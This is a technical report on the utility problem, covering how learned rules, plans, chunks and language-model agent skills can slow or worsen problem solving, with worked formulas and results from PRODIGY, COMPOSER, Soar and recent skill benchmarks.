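# When accumulated learned knowledge degrades an agent's performance

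## How agents store what they learn

A program that learns from experience usually does so by storing rules, plans, solved problems or notes. Sometimes an addition makes the program perform worse, even though its designers expected it to help or, at worst, go unused. *Information Filtering* (Markovitch and Scott, 1993) describes LASSY, a program meant to answer questions faster in the logic-programming language Prolog by storing facts it had already proved. After LASSY had practised on 25 problems, a separate set of test problems took about twice as much work as before, although every stored fact was true.

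Using learned knowledge can hurt a system's performance more than it helps. Researchers working on rule-learning programs named this the utility problem in the 1980s, and it has returned with agents built on language models, which collect skills, memories and documents. Markovitch and Scott call knowledge harmful if removing it would improve the system's performance. This report discusses knowledge in terms of knowledge elements, which are stored items that a system can each add or remove on its own.

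The utility problem, in which learned knowledge degrades a program's performance, undermines the assumption that more knowledge is better. It does not refute the "knowledge as power" hypothesis, whose wide acceptance Markovitch and Scott rank as the most important development in AI research during the 1970s. As Bruce Buchanan and Edward Feigenbaum stated it in 1982, the hypothesis holds that a program's power to do its task well depends primarily on the quantity and quality of its knowledge about that task. Supplying that knowledge by hand was slow and sometimes impossible, so researchers turned to programs that could gather it for themselves. Such programs can acquire far more knowledge than their developers could type in, but less intelligence goes into choosing it, so its quality may drop.

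### Problem solving as search

Most of the early work treats problem solving as search. For example, *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) uses the Eight Puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three frame with one empty cell. The only legal move is to slide a neighbouring tile into the empty cell. Each arrangement of the tiles is a state, and each slide is an action (the older literature says "operator"). A solution is a sequence of actions from the starting state to the goal state.

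With the gap in a corner there are two possible slides, at the middle of an edge three, and in the centre four. The number of options open at each step is the branching factor. A solver that knows only the rules of the puzzle has to try sequences until one works, and the number of sequences grows very fast. Francis and Ram (1994), in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, give the usual estimate: with branching factor *b* and a solution *d* steps away, blind search examines about *b*<sup>*d*</sup> states. If *b* is 3, a solution ten steps away means about 59,000 states, and one twenty steps away about 3.5 billion. (The Eight Puzzle itself has only 181,440 reachable arrangements, so a solver that remembers where it has been can do much better. Most problems of interest are not so small.)

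Learned knowledge can cut this cost by reducing *b* or *d*. Zito-Wolf's *Book Review* (1991) of Steven Minton's monograph on the PRODIGY learning system distinguishes the period's two main kinds of stored knowledge in this way. Control rules narrow the search by reducing *b*, and macro-operators shorten it by reducing *d*.

### Macro-operators

A macro-operator is a stored sequence of actions that a problem solver can apply as a single action. The idea goes back at least to STRIPS, a planning program that the Stanford Research Institute built for a mobile robot. STRIPS describes each action by its preconditions and by which facts it makes true or false. For example, the robot can go through a door only if it is next to the door and the door is open. Afterwards, the robot is in the new room and no longer in the old one.

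*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) added a way for the planning program STRIPS to save and reuse plans. STRIPS takes a plan that worked, replaces the particular boxes, doors and rooms in it with variables, and stores the result with a table showing which steps supply the preconditions of later steps. The table lets STRIPS later extract only the steps it needs. For example, it can take a stored plan for pushing two boxes together and leaving the room, remove the pushing steps, and use the rest as a plan for leaving the room.

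They tried this on five problems in a simulated floor of rooms, doors and boxes, with and without the stored plans. The first problem took the same time either way, since there was nothing to reuse. Stored plans cut the time for the second from 9 minutes 42 seconds to 3 minutes 54, and for the fourth from 14 minutes 9 seconds to 4 minutes 37. The time for the third fell only from 7 minutes 3 seconds to 6 minutes 34. STRIPS solved the fifth only with its stored plans, finding an eleven-step solution in just over 9 minutes. So knowledge that only saves time can also widen a system's competence, the range of problems it can solve, because a solver with limited time fails on problems that take too long.

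These numbers come from a favorable test, because Fikes and colleagues designed the sequence to show the different uses of a stored plan, and each problem builds on the ones before it. They also warned that a system that learns plans must have some way of forgetting old ones or risk being "swamped by an ever-increasing repertoire of stored plans". STRIPS already erased any macro-operator that a larger one wholly contained, which left two of the five at the end of the sequence. For the general case, they suggested counting how often the program used each plan and dropping the rarely used ones, but they did not try it.

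### Control rules and chunks

Unlike a macro-operator, which adds a new action, a control rule guides a solver's choice among the options it already has. It marks an option as one to select, reject or prefer over another. A simple control rule for the Eight Puzzle would reject any slide that undoes the previous one.

PRODIGY acquires its control rules by explanation-based learning, which works from a single example and a body of facts about the domain that it assumes is complete and correct. Many other learning methods instead compare a large number of examples and extract what they have in common. When a choice during planning leads to a dead end, PRODIGY proves from the known facts that the choice had to fail. It keeps only the conditions that the proof relied on and forms a rule that rejects the choice wherever those conditions hold. PRODIGY also learns rules from successes and from cases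 in which reaching one goal undid another. It applies its rules to four decisions: which state to work on next, which goal to pursue there, which action to use, and which objects to use it on.

Zito-Wolf reports that PRODIGY solved problems two to three times faster with its learned rules, nearly as fast as with rules that people had written by hand. It achieved this by comparing the effort each rule required with the effort it saved, and discarding most of the rules. Typically only about 20 percent remained. The effort of testing whether a rule applies to the present situation is called match cost. PRODIGY tests its rules at every step of the search, whether or not they turn out to apply. *Acquiring effective search control rules*, an early paper on the system, states that over time the benefits of applying a rule must outweigh the effort of checking whether it applies.

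Soar, the architecture that Laird and colleagues describe, learns as a by-product of resolving impasses. It stores all its long-term knowledge as condition-action rules. At each decision, every rule whose conditions hold fires. If the rules together settle what to do, Soar does it; otherwise, it sets up a subgoal to resolve the impasse. In one Eight Puzzle example, three slides are possible and no rule favours any of them. Soar tries one out internally, finds that it brings the gap to where it should be, and returns a preference for that slide. It then builds a new rule, called a chunk, from this look-ahead. The chunk's conditions are the facts that the look-ahead used and that were present before the impasse, and its action is the look-ahead's result. When those conditions recur, the chunk fires and the impasse does not arise.

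Laird and colleagues note that Soar, by default, tries to build a chunk every time a subgoal ends. This default doesn't include a check on whether the chunk will be worth having.

Zito-Wolf observes that macro-operators, control rules and chunks are all restatements of knowledge the system already had, in light of what it has done. Researchers call them redundant knowledge because the system could derive them again from its existing knowledge. If the original knowledge is correct, so are they. False beliefs therefore cannot explain a loss of performance in these systems.

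### Cases

Case-based reasoning, which developed in the 1980s, stores whole problem-solving episodes instead of extracting rules from them. Each episode includes the problem, the solution and often notes on how the solution was found. Given a new problem, the system retrieves the most similar old case, adapts its solution, tests and repairs the result, and stores the new episode. For example, a planner asked to fetch a crate from the cellar might retrieve its plan for fetching a box from the attic and change the location.

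The library grows with every problem solved, so it can also slow the system down. A control-rule system tests its rules at each step, whereas in Francis and Ram's model a case-based system searches its library once per problem and spends the rest of its effort on adaptation. According to their analysis, this makes case-based systems more resistant to being slowed down by what they have stored, though not immune. The analysis compares two simplified designs mathematically and assumes that one step of adaptation takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary search.

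### Skills, memories and documents in language-model agents

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. An agent built on one is a program that repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions it proposes (such as running code, opening a web page or editing a file) and feeds the results back to it. What the network learned in training is stored in its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. Most agents don't change the weights while they work, so they have to store what they learn elsewhere, usually as text or code in files or a database.

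Stored text affects the model only when it is in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time. The windows of current models often hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The instructions, the conversation so far, the output of tools and anything fetched from storage all share that space. A store can easily outgrow the window, and even when everything fits, including it all gives the model more text to process and to search for what matters. An agent therefore needs some way to select which stored text to include.

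A common method is retrieval by similarity. A second, smaller network converts each stored text into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a task comes in, the same network converts the task description, or a query based on it, into a vector *q*. The system then scores each stored vector *v* by the cosine of the angle between the two,

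cos(*q*, *v*) = (*q* · *v*) / (|*q*| |*v*|),

and copies the texts with the highest scores, perhaps the top five, into the context window. The score measures resemblance. It does not measure whether the text will help, and the gap between the two leaves room for distractors, stored items that look relevant to the task and do nothing for it.

Three kinds of store use this mechanism or a similar one. A document store holds reference material such as manuals, web pages or a company's files, most of which the agent did not write. Agent memory holds records of past tasks, or lessons that the model drew from them. For example, after a failed attempt to install some software, it might hold a note that a certain package must be installed first. A skill library holds reusable procedures, written as instructions, code or both.

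Agents usually load skills in two steps. Each skill has a short description and a longer body. A skill for filling in forms, for example, might have a one-line description and three pages of procedure. The agent first puts the descriptions into the context window, either all of them or a handful selected by similarity, and the model uses them to decide whether any skill fits the task. If one does, the agent loads its body, and the model follows the instructions or runs the code.

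Skills closely resemble the older macro-operators, and remembered tasks resemble cases, but the test for when to use a skill is less exact. STRIPS checked a macro-operator's preconditions by logical proof, and a chunk fires only if its conditions match exactly. With a skill, the model infers from a sentence or two of prose whether the procedure applies, and it can be wrong. A stored lesson is also not guaranteed to be true, because it is the model's own explanation of why something happened, whereas a chunk follows from Soar's existing knowledge.

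### Harm from additions, not from erasure

Catastrophic forgetting, a better-known way that learning can make neural networks worse, is a separate problem. Further training changes the same weights that held older abilities, so a network trained on one task and then only on another may do badly at the first. In the systems described here, the old knowledge remains intact. LASSY kept its entire original database, with the extra facts placed in front of it. Deleting the right elements would in principle restore the earlier performance, so forgetting is one possible remedy for these systems.

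Added knowledge can harm an agent in three ways. One is slowdown, which gave the utility problem its name. The system still finds its answers, but searching the stored knowledge, or following up the extra options it creates, takes more effort than the knowledge saves.

Interference occurs when a stored element, even a good one, keeps the agent from using something better. The agent picks the wrong one of two similar skills, or a retrieved page distracts the model from the question. Older systems had a version of this problem too. Tambe and Rosenbloom point out in *On the Masking Effect* that a solver with a stored solution may miss a better one that it would have found by solving the problem with its original knowledge.

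An agent behaves wrongly when the knowledge it has stored is mistaken, or when it applies that knowledge where it does not hold. An early example is Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which learned from the games it played. Markovitch and Scott cite it as a program that got worse at checkers after playing against a poor opponent.

These categories overlap. If a program with a time limit becomes slow enough, it will fail on problems it used to solve, and an agent that picks the wrong skill may then do the wrong thing with it.

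## The utility of a piece of knowledge and how to measure it

Deleting the right elements would restore an agent's earlier performance, but identifying them requires comparing how well the system performs with and without each one. Checking whether the elements are true would not reveal which ones to delete, since every fact that LASSY stored was true.

Markovitch and Scott define utility by that comparison. The utility of a change to a system's knowledge is the difference it makes to the expected performance of a particular problem solver on problems drawn from a particular set. The utility of one knowledge element is the utility of adding it. For an element *e*, existing knowledge *K* and problems *p*,

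*U*(*e*) = E[perf(*K* + *e*, *p*)] − E[perf(*K*, *p*)].

Here perf is the solver's performance score, where higher is better, and E averages it over the problems, weighted by how often each comes up. An element is harmful if *U*(*e*) is negative.

Whether a piece of knowledge helps or harms an agent, and by how much, depends on the set of problems, the problem solver, the other knowledge available and the criterion for judging performance. For example, a robot's stored plan for fetching a box from the cellar is useless if all the robot's jobs are upstairs. It is of little use to a planner that can quickly work it out again, or to one that already has a nearly identical plan. If the plan is quick to find but sends the robot by a longer route, it helps if performance is judged by planning time but may hurt if it is judged by walking time.

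This definition covers only what happens while the system solves problems. Markovitch and Scott treat the effort of acquiring knowledge, and the memory it fills, as overheads to spread over the problems the system later solves. Memory use can also be a continuing overhead, because once memory is full, each new element displaces an old one and the system loses the old one's value.

### False knowledge that helps and true knowledge that hurts

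Markovitch and Scott list three properties that can make an element harmful: incorrectness, irrelevance and redundancy.

Incorrect knowledge can have positive utility. Their example is a generalization that holds in most cases and fails in a few. Suppose the robot stores the belief that the cellar door is unlocked, which is right 95 times in 100. The belief saves 10 seconds of checking each time it is right and wastes a minute each time it is wrong. Over a hundred trips, the false belief saves 950 seconds and wastes 300.

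An element is irrelevant if the solver cannot use it to derive a solution to any of its problems. Such an element makes the store slower to search without ever helping, though good indexing reduces the slowdown. Markovitch and Scott add that knowledge which is rarely relevant is also likely to do harm, unless it helps a great deal when it is relevant.

Redundancy is harder to judge. Redundant knowledge, such as LASSY's stored facts, can save a system from repeating a long search, but it also gives the system more to search through. Markovitch and Scott found it difficult to devise rules of thumb for estimating the utility of redundant knowledge because it can be either very useful or very harmful.

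They knew of no harmful knowledge that was correct, significantly relevant and non-redundant. That claim depends heavily on the word "significantly". A fact might let a solver crack one problem in twenty that it could not solve before, but take so long to check that the solver runs out of time on two others. The fact is correct and non-redundant, but whether it is significantly relevant seems to depend on whether it helps more than it hurts, which is the question the list was meant to help answer.

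### Minton's formula

For the control rules in PRODIGY, Minton turned the general idea into something a program can compute. Chaudhry and Holder, in *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning*, give the formula as

utility = (average saving × frequency of application) − average match cost.

The average saving is the search time that the rule eliminates when it applies. The frequency is the probability that the rule applies when PRODIGY tests it, and the match cost is the average time the test takes. This measure is the special case of Markovitch and Scott's definition where the only change is adding or deleting a rule and the only criterion is search time.

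Suppose a rule takes 2 milliseconds to test at every decision, applies at one decision in 50, and saves 80 milliseconds when it does. Its average saving is 80/50 = 1.6 milliseconds per decision, so its utility is 1.6 − 2 = −0.4 milliseconds per decision. Over 10,000 decisions it wastes 4 seconds, even though it saves 40 times the time it takes to test whenever it applies. To break even, it would have to apply at one decision in 40.

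The rule would also be worth keeping if the programmer halved its match time to 1 millisecond, because it would then save a net 0.6 milliseconds per decision. But some of Soar's chunks took longer to match than the problem solving they replaced.

### Why utilities do not add up

Measuring each rule once and deleting those with negative utility fails when rules overlap. For example, rules A and B may be redundant, each saving the same 10 units of search and taking 3 units to match.

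| Rules stored | Search saved | Match cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| B only | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Both | 10 | 6 | 4 |

With both rules in place, A has a utility of −3, because removing it would avoid its match cost without losing any savings. The same is true of B. A program that measured both and then deleted both would lose the 4 units they had been gaining together. It should instead delete one and measure again, because the remaining rule then has a utility of +7.

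Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *An Analysis of Learning to Plan as a Search Problem*, point out that two control rules may also form a good strategy together even if each does harm alone. Markovitch and Scott note that assessing one element exactly would therefore require considering it alongside every subset of the others. Twenty other elements have more than a million subsets. In one of Gratch and DeJong's test domains, the system proposed 57 distinct rules. The order of adoption can matter too, so they estimated about 10<sup>76</sup> possible sequences.

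### How PRODIGY chose its rules

PRODIGY avoids this explosion by treating the rules as independent and estimating the terms of Minton's formula as it runs. When it learns a rule, it first compresses the rule's conditions, which are usually long-winded because they come from an explanation. It works out in advance whatever parts it can and simplifies others with domain-specific transformations. It then discards the rule if matching it takes more time than the rule would have saved on the problem that produced it.

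When a rule passes, PRODIGY starts using it provisionally and measures its match cost directly on later problems. Each time the rule applies, PRODIGY adds the saving estimated from the original problem to the rule's total savings. When the total match cost exceeds the total estimated savings, PRODIGY discards the rule.

Minton tested PRODIGY on stacking blocks, moving a robot among rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop, using several hundred randomly generated problems in all. In each domain, PRODIGY first learned from selected training problems, then went through a settling period in which it only evaluated its rules, and was then tested on problems of increasing difficulty. Its two- to threefold speedup was measured in these tests. In two of the three domains, PRODIGY also outperformed a system that learned macro-operators.

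According to Zito-Wolf, Minton examined the stages separately and showed that explanation-based learning alone was not enough, and that compression and utility evaluation were both critical to PRODIGY's performance. This fits the formula, in which an otherwise useful rule can hurt performance if testing it takes too long.

Zito-Wolf also raises doubts about how far the results extend. Rules that cut the branching factor at every step should give a benefit that grows exponentially with problem size, but the data do not clearly show this. Minton arranged the training problems from easy to hard because complicated ones tended to produce overly specific rules, but an agent in actual use may not encounter problems in that order. Finally, useless rules can receive part of the credit that belongs to good ones, which makes PRODIGY misjudge both.

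### When explanation-based learning pays

Most of PRODIGY's useful rules came from failures and interfering goals, and few came from successes. Etzioni's *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990) argues that this is because PRODIGY depends on finding nonrecursive explanations.

An explanation is recursive if it establishes a fact using another fact of the same kind. For example, the robot can reach the kitchen because it can reach the hall, and it can reach the hall because it can reach the porch. A rule built from this explanation covers only routes of that length. A longer route needs another rule with more conditions, so the store fills with rules that are slow to check and rarely apply. By contrast, the explanation that the robot cannot lift a box because the box is too heavy gives a short rule that applies everywhere. Explanations of success tend to be recursive, unlike explanations of failure.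 Subramanian and Feldman, in *The Utility of EBL in Recursive Domain Theories* (1990), found that learning recursive macro-rules was not worthwhile without very strong assumptions about which problems would come up later.

If the structure of the explanations is what matters, a program might find good control rules by analysing the domain's definition, without solving any training problems. Etzioni (1991) built a program, STATIC, that did this. In Minton's three domains, STATIC acquired its rules 26 to 77 times faster than PRODIGY's own learning component, and sped up the planner by up to three times as much. This is strong evidence that PRODIGY's success owed a good deal to the structure of the domains, but weaker evidence that nonrecursive rules are reliably useful, because STATIC generated different rules from PRODIGY's and so more than one thing had changed.

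### COMPOSER's statistical test

Gratch and DeJong (1992) criticized PRODIGY's method more directly in *COMPOSER*. They objected that PRODIGY estimates a rule's saving from a single problem, which may not be typical, and ignores interactions between rules. They found that these shortcuts could leave PRODIGY with a planner ten times slower than the one it started with.

Their own system, COMPOSER, uses the same planner and proposes rules in the same way, but accepts them differently. While a rule is a candidate, COMPOSER tests its conditions at every decision but does not act on it. After solving the problem, COMPOSER goes back over the search, adds up the time spent on paths the rule would have cut off, and subtracts the time spent testing the rule's conditions. It can therefore measure every candidate by solving the problem once. The straightforward alternative would be to solve each problem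 once without any candidates and once more with each of them.

COMPOSER then collects measurements until it is confident whether a rule's average effect is positive or negative. If *m* is the average utility over *n* problems and *s* is the standard deviation, it continues until

*n* > *a*² × *s*² / *m*²,

with a minimum of three problems. The constant *a* depends on how much error the user will tolerate, and is about 1.64 for an error rate of 10 percent. Suppose a rule saves 5 seconds per problem on average, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. The condition requires 11 problems. If the average saving is only 1 second with the same spread, it requires about 270. Rules with large effects are cheap to judge, and rules with small effects are expensive.

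When several rules pass with positive utility, COMPOSER adopts the best one and discards its statistics on the remaining candidates, since they were measured on the planner without the new rule. This handles the overlapping rules A and B. After adopting A, COMPOSER measures B again and rejects it, because B now only adds matching time. The method still misses pairs of rules that help only in combination, since it would adopt neither rule alone.

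Gratch and DeJong compared the systems in three domains, training on 100 problems and testing on another 100, and repeated this eight times. In one domain, BIN-WORLD, no available rule seemed to help. COMPOSER adopted none, and its planner took 346 seconds on the test problems, the same as without learning. With the rules that PRODIGY's method chose, the planner took 6,020 seconds, about 17 times as long. COMPOSER's planner was also faster in the other two domains.

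Across all the trials, COMPOSER adopted 43 rules, of which 39 improved the planner and 4 slowed it down, an error rate of about 9 percent against an intended 10. It needed 15 problems on average, and at most 85, to reach a decision. PALO, another statistical system, offers a stricter guarantee but needs far more data. In this comparison it adopted no rules within the first 100 problems, though with more training it beat COMPOSER in one domain.

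The same experiments tested Etzioni's hypothesis. Gratch and DeJong gave PRODIGY's planner every nonrecursive rule that its learning component proposed, and got the worst results in all three domains. The best rules were nonrecursive, but so were many harmful ones, including the rule responsible for most of the slowdown in BIN-WORLD. Being nonrecursive may be close to necessary for a control rule to be useful, but it is not sufficient.

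An alternative to measuring every rule is to keep them all and decide when to stop learning, as Holder and Chaudhry did in *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning*. In the small domains they studied, solving test problems took the least effort after fewer than five training problems. With a simple sentence parser, for instance, effort was lowest after the fourth training problem and then rose steadily through the eighteenth. Stopping early saves a lot of training, but Holder and Chaudhry concede that finding the best stopping point takes a large separate set of test problems. That point can also come before any training. When Chaudhry and Holder built a domain in which the solver never had more than one rule to choose from, control rules added effort from the first example onwards.

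### Running an agent with and without a skill

Researchers usually measure a language-model agent's performance by the share of tasks it completes. The closest equivalent to Markovitch and Scott's definition is a paired comparison, in which the experimenter runs the agent on the same tasks with and without a skill and keeps everything else fixed. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently, so the experimenter repeats the runs to average out chance.

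*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 87 tasks in eight domains. Experts had selected skills for each task. The study tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and loads its skills. Each combination attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. The average success rate was 33.9 percent without the skills and 50.5 percent with them.

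All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in one harness and 11.1 in another. The average gain was 28.8 points on natural science tasks, 11.6 on software engineering, and 9.7 on mathematics and operations research. As in the older systems, the benefit depends on the solver and the problems.

These averages are a poor guide to how much a randomly chosen skill would help. Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, so the benchmark tests suitable skills on tasks where skills matter. The task set also changes between studies. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that only 79 of its 87 SkillsBench tasks were among the 86 in an earlier study, and that some of the shared tasks have new instructions or skills, so scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

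Three runs per task are also too few to judge a single skill. Assuming the runs are independent, a skill that raises an agent's chance of success from 45 to 55 percent would need about 134 pairs of runs by COMPOSER's criterion, which is a lot of computing for one entry in a library.

In a third condition, Li and colleagues had agents write their own skills before attempting each task. In all three combinations they tried, the success rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without skills. Some skills stated errors with confidence, and the agent never found others when it needed them. Writing the skills also left less effort for solving the task. Markovitch and Scott's definition excludes the effort of acquiring knowledge, so by that definition the skills may have been less harmful than these figures suggest.

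Skills that people have selected can do harm too. *SKILLFORGE* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues, apparently SkillsBench, as confirming that curated libraries contain skills that hurt performance. That benchmark's averages don't show this, because every combination and every domain improved. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) gives more direct evidence by testing 98 publicly available software engineering skills one at a time, each on a real code repository. Only a few helped, by up to 17.7 points, and the worst lowered performance by 17.0 points. The most extreme results among 98 skills will be partly due to luck, but the benchmark also identifies a way that skills do harm, which is by leading agents to follow the skill's template instead of the task's explicit instructions.

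In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 528 sets of three runs to see what a skill changes during a run. In each set, an agent worked once with no stored experience, once with cleaned-up records of past attempts, and once with a skill distilled from those records. It succeeded 59.1 percent of the time with no stored experience, 55.9 percent with the records and 61.9 percent with the skill.

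The skill outperformed the records by 6.06 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.76 to 11.36. If the comparison with no stored experience is about as noisy, its 2.8-point difference could easily be due to chance. The effect of skills depended heavily on the attempts they were distilled from. On one set of command-line tasks, an agent succeeded 59 percent of the time unaided, 75 percent with skills distilled from five successful attempts, and 52 percent with skills distilled from five failed attempts.

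Jiang and colleagues then had a language model classify how each skill had worked. The skill gave the agent a procedure to follow in 65.7 percent of cases and supplied knowledge the agent lacked in only 4.5 percent. Most of these skills therefore look closer to redundant knowledge than to new facts, since the agent could often have worked out the steps itself, though less reliably. The raw records took up time, as a slow rule does, and 10.6 percent of runs with them failed by running out of time, compared with 1.7 percent of runs with nothing stored.

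In 10 percent of the runs with a skill, the agent misapplied the guidance or ignored it. Often the advice was plausible, but the agent followed it mechanically or overlooked a condition. Markovitch and Scott's list does not include this kind of harm. An element can be correct, relevant and new, and still make an agent perform worse because the agent uses it badly.

Some systems avoid paired runs by scoring skills during ordinary use. Ge and colleagues' SkillForge scores a skill by the success rate of the episodes in which it retrieved that skill. This rate does not measure utility, because it also depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose one skill comes up on hard tasks and raises success from 20 to 40 percent, while another comes up on easy tasks and lowers it from 90 to 80 percent. The helpful skill scores 0.4 and the harmful one 0.8, which is above the 0.7 that SkillForge requires before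 it rates a skill as stable. Every skill retrieved in an episode also gets the same credit, so a useless skill can score well when it is retrieved with a good one. A policy that deletes skills by such a score can therefore delete helpful skills and keep useless or harmful ones.

### Whether agents reuse what they store

A system can improve after gaining a library even if the library didn't cause the improvement. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined two mathematics systems with reported gains in accuracy. LEGO-Prover writes proofs for the proof checker Isabelle and stores lemmas, small theorems meant for use in later proofs. TroVE writes Python programs to answer maths questions and stores helper functions.

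LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas. In the published records of its successful attempts, only 1,233 were given to the model that wrote the final proofs. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in more than two. Matching lemmas by name, to allow for rewording, raises the number of reused lemmas to six.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then gave each problem its own store, so that nothing could carry over between problems. On a sample of 12 problems, this version solved one fewer than the original. They suggest that the system gained mainly from breaking problems into parts and retrying failed steps. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from sharing, and a library has fewer chances to help across 12 problems than across hundreds.

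The TroVE result is stronger. TroVE makes 15 attempts at each question and takes the most common answer. Five attempts use the library, five try to create a new function, and five do neither. Its libraries ended up with 15 functions, and correct solutions to the 3,201 test questions reused them three times (a test for prime numbers twice and a test for perfect squares once). When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues replaced the five library attempts with more of the other kinds, accuracy on number theory rose from 25.8 to 29.0 percent. The version without reuse did better in three of the four subjects they tested, significantly in two.

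Part of the reason may be the questions, which Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect are too varied for stored functions to help. They also suspect that Python's standard libraries already cover what the questions have in common. In a follow-up on LEGO-Prover, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), they again found strong reasons for scepticism. They called for researchers to check how systems actually use their libraries and to give baseline systems the same computing budget. Otherwise, a gain from extra calls to the model can be mistaken for a gain from stored knowledge.

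More recent agents do use their skills, at least when given suitable ones. In SkillsBench, agents usually opened the skills provided for a task, and the remaining failures often came after they had done so. Jiang and colleagues classified 61.6 percent of their runs with a skill as successes guided by the skill. Those skills came from past attempts, so the finding about mathematical libraries does not extend to everything an agent learns.

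It is less clear whether agents do as well when they must choose skills themselves. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that almost all the evidence on skills comes from agents that start with no memory of earlier work and with the right skill already chosen for them. It is designed to compare no skill, a hand-picked skill and automatic choice from an installed library, each with and without memories of earlier work. The November 2026 version describes the method and tasks but reports no results yet.

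## When finding the right rule takes longer than it saves

A rule-based program such as PRODIGY or Soar keeps testing its learned rules, including those that never apply, whereas a language-model agent may leave most of its skills unopened. Minton's formula subtracts this testing time, called the match cost, from a rule's savings. A single rule may take longer to test than the search it replaces, or many rules that are each quick to test may together slow the program down. The two problems need different remedies, and researchers developed several of them on Soar.

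### Expensive chunks

Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured how chunking affected the number of actions Soar's rules carried out to complete each of eight small tasks, and the time Soar spent matching rules per action. Chunking reduced the number of actions in every task by a factor of between 5 and 14. In four tasks, including the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a sheep and some cabbage across a river, total matching time fell to between a tenth and a fifth of its original level. In the other four, matching per action slowed enough to cancel or outweigh the gain.

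| Task | Reduction in actions | Increase in matching time per action | Total matching time after learning (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Puzzle | 6.5-fold | 7-fold | 1.0 |
| Finding a path on a grid | 13.5-fold | 17-fold | 1.2 |
| Placing two queens on a 3×3 board | 5.2-fold | 17-fold | 3.1 |
| Completing a magic square | 6.6-fold | 25-fold | 4.0 |

The fourfold slowdown on the magic square came from just five chunks.

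Matching is only part of the running time. In a second set of runs, on a different version of Soar, total time rose from 13.9 to 18.7 seconds for the magic square, from 4.5 to 13.5 for the queens and from 28.7 to 34.6 for the Eight Puzzle. It still fell for the grid task, from 23.4 to 12.7 seconds.

Tambe and colleagues call the chunks responsible "expensive chunks". They found them in only these four of the several dozen tasks that people had programmed in Soar, though three more cases turned up after the study. But the measurements understate how bad expensive chunks can get, because they had to shrink the four problems to keep them tractable after learning.

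### How a directed search becomes an exhaustive one

The grid task shows why finding the right rule can take so long. Each point on a large grid is connected to its four neighbours, and Soar has to get from point A to point B in four steps, going up, right, up and right. At each point the matcher finds four possible moves, and a heuristic or outside advice picks the right one.

Tambe and colleagues measure matching work by counting partial matches, which are combinations of facts that satisfy the first few conditions of a rule. (The papers call these tokens, but they are unrelated to language model tokens.) In this simplified account, the original search produces four partial matches at each of four steps, or 16 in all.

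Soar then builds a chunk from what it did. The chunk is in effect a rule to prefer the move to *y* if the current point is *x*, the goal is *d*, and *x* is connected to *y*, *y* to *z*, *z* to *w* and *w* to *d*. The rule doesn't record which way the path turned, so it applies to any two points joined by a path of four steps, which looks like excellent generalization.

To test the chunk, however, the matcher has to look for such a path. It follows all four connections from *x*, then all four from each of those points, and so on. That makes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches in a single step, where the original search needed four. The 256 complete paths lead to only 25 different points, and Soar needed just one path to one of them.

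For a path of *p* steps, matching the chunk requires (4<sup>*p*+1</sup> − 4)/3 partial matches. For ten steps, that is about 1.4 million, compared with 40 for the directed search that produced the chunk.

The matcher can't take the shortcut that the original search took, because it is a fixed procedure that finds every way a rule can match. Soar's control rules guide the choice of moves but have no influence inside the matcher, so once learning has moved the search there, knowledge can no longer guide it.

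A better matcher would help only up to a point. Matching time depends heavily on the order in which the matcher tests a rule's conditions, since testing a restrictive condition early keeps the number of partial matches down. Tambe and colleagues wrote a program that found the best possible order, which made matching two to three times faster in the four problem tasks, but the program took up to an hour per rule. Even with the best order, matching still takes exponential time in the worst case. A chunk's conditions can describe any network of connections, and matching the chunk then means finding that network inside the larger network of known facts. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

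The sheer number of conditions explains much less. Expensive chunks had 23 conditions on average and cheap ones 18.

### Restricting the rule language

Tambe and colleagues restrict the rule language so that it cannot express chunks that are slow to match. In the original grid task, each point has an attribute called "connected" with four values, one for each neighbour. The restricted language allows only one value per attribute, so the programmer has to replace "connected" with "up", "down", "left" and "right". Once the matcher knows the current point, the condition "the point above it" can match only one fact. The number of partial matches for a chunk then grows no faster than the number of its conditions, so the four-step chunk produces 4 partial matches instead of 340.

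The new chunk is less general than the old one. It covers only the route up, right, up, right, so Soar needs 25 such chunks to reach every point that the old one could. Together, they leave out only duplicate routes to the same point. In this example, they still need less matching than the old chunk, since 25 chunks at 4 partial matches each come to 100. The difference is far larger for ten-step paths, where 121 restricted chunks need 1,210 partial matches in total, compared with 1.4 million for the old kind.

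The restriction saves nothing when there are no duplicate routes, as in a tree, where each leaf has exactly one path from the root. If Soar eventually needs to reach every leaf, the restricted language requires a separate chunk for each one, and matching all of them takes as much work as matching the single general chunk. Tambe and colleagues argue that Soar is still better off with the restriction, because the matching work grows one path at a time and Soar does none for leaves it has not visited. The general chunk adds all the work as soon as Soar learns it.

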